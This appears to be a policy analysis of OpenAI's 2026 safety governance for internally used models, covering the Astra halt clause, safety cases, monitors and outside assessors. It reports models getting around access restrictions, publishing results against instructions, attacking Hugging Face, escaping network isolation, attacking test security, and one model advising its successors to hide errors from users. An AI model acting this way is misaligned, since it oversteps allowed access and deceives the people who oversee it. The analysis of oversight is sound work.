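The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI developers what safety testing they required before broad internal deployment. Its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) contains answers from OpenAI, xAI, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. One developer reported formal requirements that were less strict than its rules for external release, and another reported none. OpenAI wrote its own answer, saying that models at the Critical threshold, or forecast to reach it, would need extra safeguards during development whether or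 not it released them, and that it had no such models.

The institute also asked which safeguards each company required for broad internal use. One developer selected five, including live monitoring and limits on who could use helpful-only models, and another selected only keeping logs for at least 30 days. OpenAI referred back to its earlier answer, so it reported no safeguards for models below Critical, although version 2 includes misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of models rated High in cybersecurity. The answer may simply have been brief, but the first two incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 involved models it had not rated Critical.

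The survey also covered the timing of outside tests. One developer said outsiders had tested for situational awareness, scheming and cyberattack skills before broad internal deployment. Another said outsiders had finished their tests only after broad internal deployment.

### A research model withdrawn and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew its staff's access to a model. The model could work alone for very long periods, and in May OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, it did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

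One incident happened during AI research, when OpenAI was evaluating the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better training schedule. Its users had told it to post the results only on the company's Slack, but it got past a restriction on outside access and published them on a public site. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leak did little harm, but it shows why a company cannot rely on undoing an agent's mistakes, since it cannot take back a research method once others have read it.

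OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, and trained this one to remember them better. Then it added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. But the user is waiting for the result, and so has the most reason to call an alarm false.

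Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command did no damage because it timed out. A reviewer who rated severity by what the model attempted, rather than by what happened, might have rated this miss as more severe.

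The replay is also modest evidence because OpenAI had built its tests and safeguards in response to these same failures, so a good result is weak evidence about new ones. OpenAI also acknowledged that a model may not repeat a misaligned action in a replay, so some apparent improvement could be due to chance. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks of use that followed, which is better evidence about unfamiliar situations, though only for behaviour that its monitors could detect.

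OpenAI's account does not mention the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group or a safety case. The model looks like one of the "significant agents deployed only internally" that version 2 of the framework can cover, and it had improved on a method for training language models. If OpenAI treated it as covered, the Safety Advisory Group should have received a Capabilities Report before staff first used the model. If the group also rated it High, a Safeguards Report should have set a minimum result for each safeguard. The phrase "considerably more" is too vague to check against such a minimum.

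### Hugging Face and the first pauses

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity test, a kind of work that OpenAI had monitored less closely than staff use. It had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work because models there combine strong abilities with access to tools and networks. It had not monitored all of the other runs in which models used tools. This was a reasonable way to use limited computing power, but it depended on OpenAI knowing in advance where the risk was.

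According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company paused frontier models on its research machines immediately after the attack wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then checked each kind of work separately before resuming it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models "intended for deployment" for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

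OpenAI uses "deployment" for internal use as well as release, so the pause on models "intended for deployment" may have included models meant only for staff. If the phrase meant only release, a research model that would never reach customers could have kept training through the two weeks, unless another restriction stopped it.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although it had made the work more urgent. Fortune also linked the pause to Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI had not used in the attack.

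### Astra and the halt clause

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, lists stricter controls, including isolated test environments, less access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring whenever Astra acts as an agent. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet these controls and let the rest continue.

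Under version 2, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune described this rule as a commitment to pause development, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described it as a requirement to slow down. OpenAI's conduct was closer to a slowdown, as the table shows.

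| | Halt clause in version 2 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches Critical | Restricted Astra when it could not rule out Critical, on 7 August; confirmed the rating on 1 September |
| Work that stops | Further development | Astra work below the new security standard, and some large training runs |
| Work that may continue | No exceptions listed | Astra work that met the standard, and smaller training runs |
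| Length | Until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard | Two weeks for some training; until 28 August for the large run; longer for some smaller work |
| Test for resuming | Safeguards specified that would meet the standard | New safety and security requirements in place, with no document titled a Critical standard |

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The clause applies once a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI acted when that was only a possibility. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had already published its new requirements, so it could argue that it had specified the safeguards and had nothing left to halt. Even if the clause applied from the evening of 6 August, OpenAI listed new controls the next day. If that list counted as specifying the safeguards, a halt was required for less than a day.

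But this defence makes the clause nearly worthless, because a company could avoid any real halt by preparing a list of safeguards before it confirms the rating. A halt is more naturally meant to give the company time to protect the model before making it stronger. Version 2 also extends "extreme caution" to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and a company that cannot rule out Critical is close to making that forecast. On this reading, OpenAI should have stopped all work that made Astra more capable on 7 August, including work that met the new security requirements.

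OpenAI's two-week pause does not settle the dispute, because it is not reliable proof that OpenAI carried out the halt clause. On 1 September, OpenAI said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident but gave no start or end date. If it began soon after the incident, some or all of it took place before OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical.

The restart of the large training run matters more for research, because the run was for future versions of Astra. On 18 August OpenAI said it was using smaller training runs to study how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the large one. It restarted the large run ten days later, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, but still held back some smaller experiments. Four days after the restart, OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical.

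OpenAI published some of its evidence about Astra along with the rating. It built tests that gave a model very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security system instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of the tests that imitated the original evaluation, and Astra never did. In another test, an automated reviewer refused an agent's action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

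These results are encouraging, but OpenAI's account does not give the number of tests. If there were 100 tests with no attempts, one could be about 95% confident that Astra would try in fewer than 3% of similar cases. With 20 tests, that limit would be about 14%. The results are also for Astra, while the restarted run was meant to produce its successors. In December, OpenAI warned that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

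OpenAI also clarified a point that version 2 leaves vague. It wrote on 1 September that its safeguards for a model like Astra have to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and that the danger of unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as release. An agent built on Astra to do AI research should therefore have misalignment safeguards. The reason is that Astra is good at hacking, so it is unclear what OpenAI would require of a model that was equally good at AI research but bad at hacking.

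Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president of research, told reporters that the company's new requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This saves money and inconvenience on weaker models, but it depends on OpenAI recognizing the risk first, and the company had underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face.

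### The September halt and the safety case guidelines

On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet despite OpenAI's network isolation. IT之家 reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The model gained access 23 days after OpenAI had restarted the large run, and the August requirements failed to contain it, whether or not it came from that run.

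The September halt was broader than anything OpenAI did in August. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quoted the company as pausing "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model to get an output, so the pause would apparently also have stopped research agents that run experiments for staff. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That condition depended on OpenAI's own judgement, so nobody outside the company could have said when it was met.

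Version 2 did not require this halt, since the framework does not commit OpenAI to stopping when its safeguards fail. OpenAI thus did more than its written rules required after an incident, but responded only partially to a possible Critical rating, where the rules are firmer. Whether something has gone wrong might therefore be a better predictor of OpenAI's actions than whether a model has crossed a threshold.

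OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, apparently while the halt was still in effect. Their three parts cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI's actions that summer suggest why all three are needed. A monitor is a technical safeguard, but it achieves little unless someone answers its alerts and has the authority to stop the run. Investigations show whether the safety case was wrong about what the model would do.

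The third part goes beyond version 2, which does not require a Safeguards Report to discuss past incidents. In a safety case for the restarted August run, OpenAI could have claimed that models in training could not reach the internet. After 20 September that claim was false for at least one environment. An investigation would have to establish whether other environments had the same weakness before OpenAI could rely on the claim again.

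OpenAI described the guidelines as initial and expected them to change. It called safety cases an aspiration because it doubted that it could make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. It argued that each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody could predict from the last one. That unpredictability is a good reason to doubt that a safety case can prove a training run safe, but a weaker reason to postpone writing one, since even a wrong argument helps people find the mistake once it is written down.

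### What internal use needed by the end of the year

Six weeks after the guidelines, OpenAI introduced its Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research workload in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. Each job gets its own identifier, and the system that runs the model checks with the Control Room that the job may continue before producing output. If the Control Room breaks down, that system refuses every request.

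This turned safety cases from an aspiration into a condition for running certain research jobs, at least on paper. It should also help later reviewers, who can ask which safety case a job relied on, though they would still have to check that the case fits the job. For example, one case might cover 5,000 jobs and assume that none of the agents can change shared code. If 50 of the jobs later gain that permission, they will still be linked to the case, but its argument will no longer apply to them.

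As Raj describes it, the rule covers research infrastructure. Staff might instead use a research agent through the systems that serve OpenAI's customers, which have a separate way to take a model down. A reviewer should therefore check where an agent ran before assuming it needed a safety case.

OpenAI's post of 18 November covers the move from research to internal use, when a model gets much wider access and so the sandbox can no longer provide most of the protection. IT之家 reported that OpenAI then relies more on alignment, protections built into the wider system, and real-time monitoring. OpenAI's priorities are to stop a model from evading security limits, leaking data or sending sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. The company also acknowledged that requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training would slow its releases.

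A monitor can in principle catch each of those actions as it happens. A safety case for internal research would also need evidence about corrupted results, which are much harder to notice. OpenAI includes them in its threat model for GPT-6.2 Astra.

In its December post on measuring alignment, OpenAI described three sources of evidence: fixed tests, observations from training and real work, and AI auditors that search for misbehaviour. One fixed test checks whether an agent will carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, which matters when a company runs thousands at once. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also tracks how often its monitors flag a model, and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It plans to make auditing a core source of evidence for safety cases "as this effort matures", so auditing does not yet seem to have that role.

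OpenAI warned that its observations of internal use reflect its researchers' habits and may not apply elsewhere. A safety case for an internal research agent could reasonably give these observations more weight than a safety case for a public release would, because they come from the setting where the agent would be used.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete safety case for a training run or an internal use. It has agreed to show safety case documents to one of its outside assessors, so some written material exists.

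### The outside assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, had studied OpenAI's models before. The other two are Transluce, a research organisation, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI said the work complemented its safety cases.

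| Assessor | What it will examine | Length and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader test of monitors awaits agreement | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
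| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027; nothing public about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's work bears most directly on internal use. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. As one reason for concern, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes OpenAI's earlier report that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A model that does this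 while helping to build its successor could pass the behaviour on.

Apollo's access will be limited to agreed models and periods. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports. It has agreed not to do either merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from an employee until OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo may report OpenAI's refusals and explain how they limit its conclusions.

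thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's plan for independent evaluators with the same access as employees. The OpenAI assessments are short pilots, and the assessors cannot read the company's Slack or talk freely to its staff. OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

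thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could establish that the monitors work well without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed a research agent before staff began to use it. Nobody outside OpenAI has agreed to answer that question. Transluce's intended follow-up comes closest, since it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models, but internal use is a separate decision.

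Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed criticised the terms more sharply. They had worked closely on METR's report about Hugging Face, and argued that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi worries that employees will now be more careful about what they tell assessors.

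In OpenAI's defence, an assessor with full access could become a route for leaks or theft, and the frameworks are meant to protect security, among other things. OpenAI also described this as a first phase, with further assessments to follow. These reasons justify limiting the assessor's access to confidential methods more easily than they justify the lack of any check on compliance, because OpenAI could show an assessor the date of each approval and the name of the approver without revealing how it trains its models.

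### How the same events would fare under Google's rules

Version 3.1 of Google's framework would have required more than OpenAI's published account shows in the case of the withdrawn model, and less in others. An agent that improves training methods fits Google's example of automating machine-learning research, and Google's tracked level for stealth covers the model's habit of getting around restrictions. If Google had judged that the model had reached that level, its governance function would have had to approve the remaining risk before staff started using the model for research. Google could still have missed the danger, as OpenAI did, if its tests had covered only short tasks.

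Google's internal-use rule would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's models were taking a test. Google would have had to rely on its security measures, its alert thresholds and whatever precautions it takes in testing. Its framework also has no equivalent of OpenAI's halt clause.

The October report on Argon is the main public evidence of how Google applies version 3.1 to a new frontier model. Google published it around the time it announced the model, but version 3.1 requires approval before a high-risk internal use begins, which could be months earlier. The report can show what Google had concluded by October. Judging whether Google met its rule on internal use would also require knowing when its researchers first used Argon to automate their work, and what assessment its reviewers had then.
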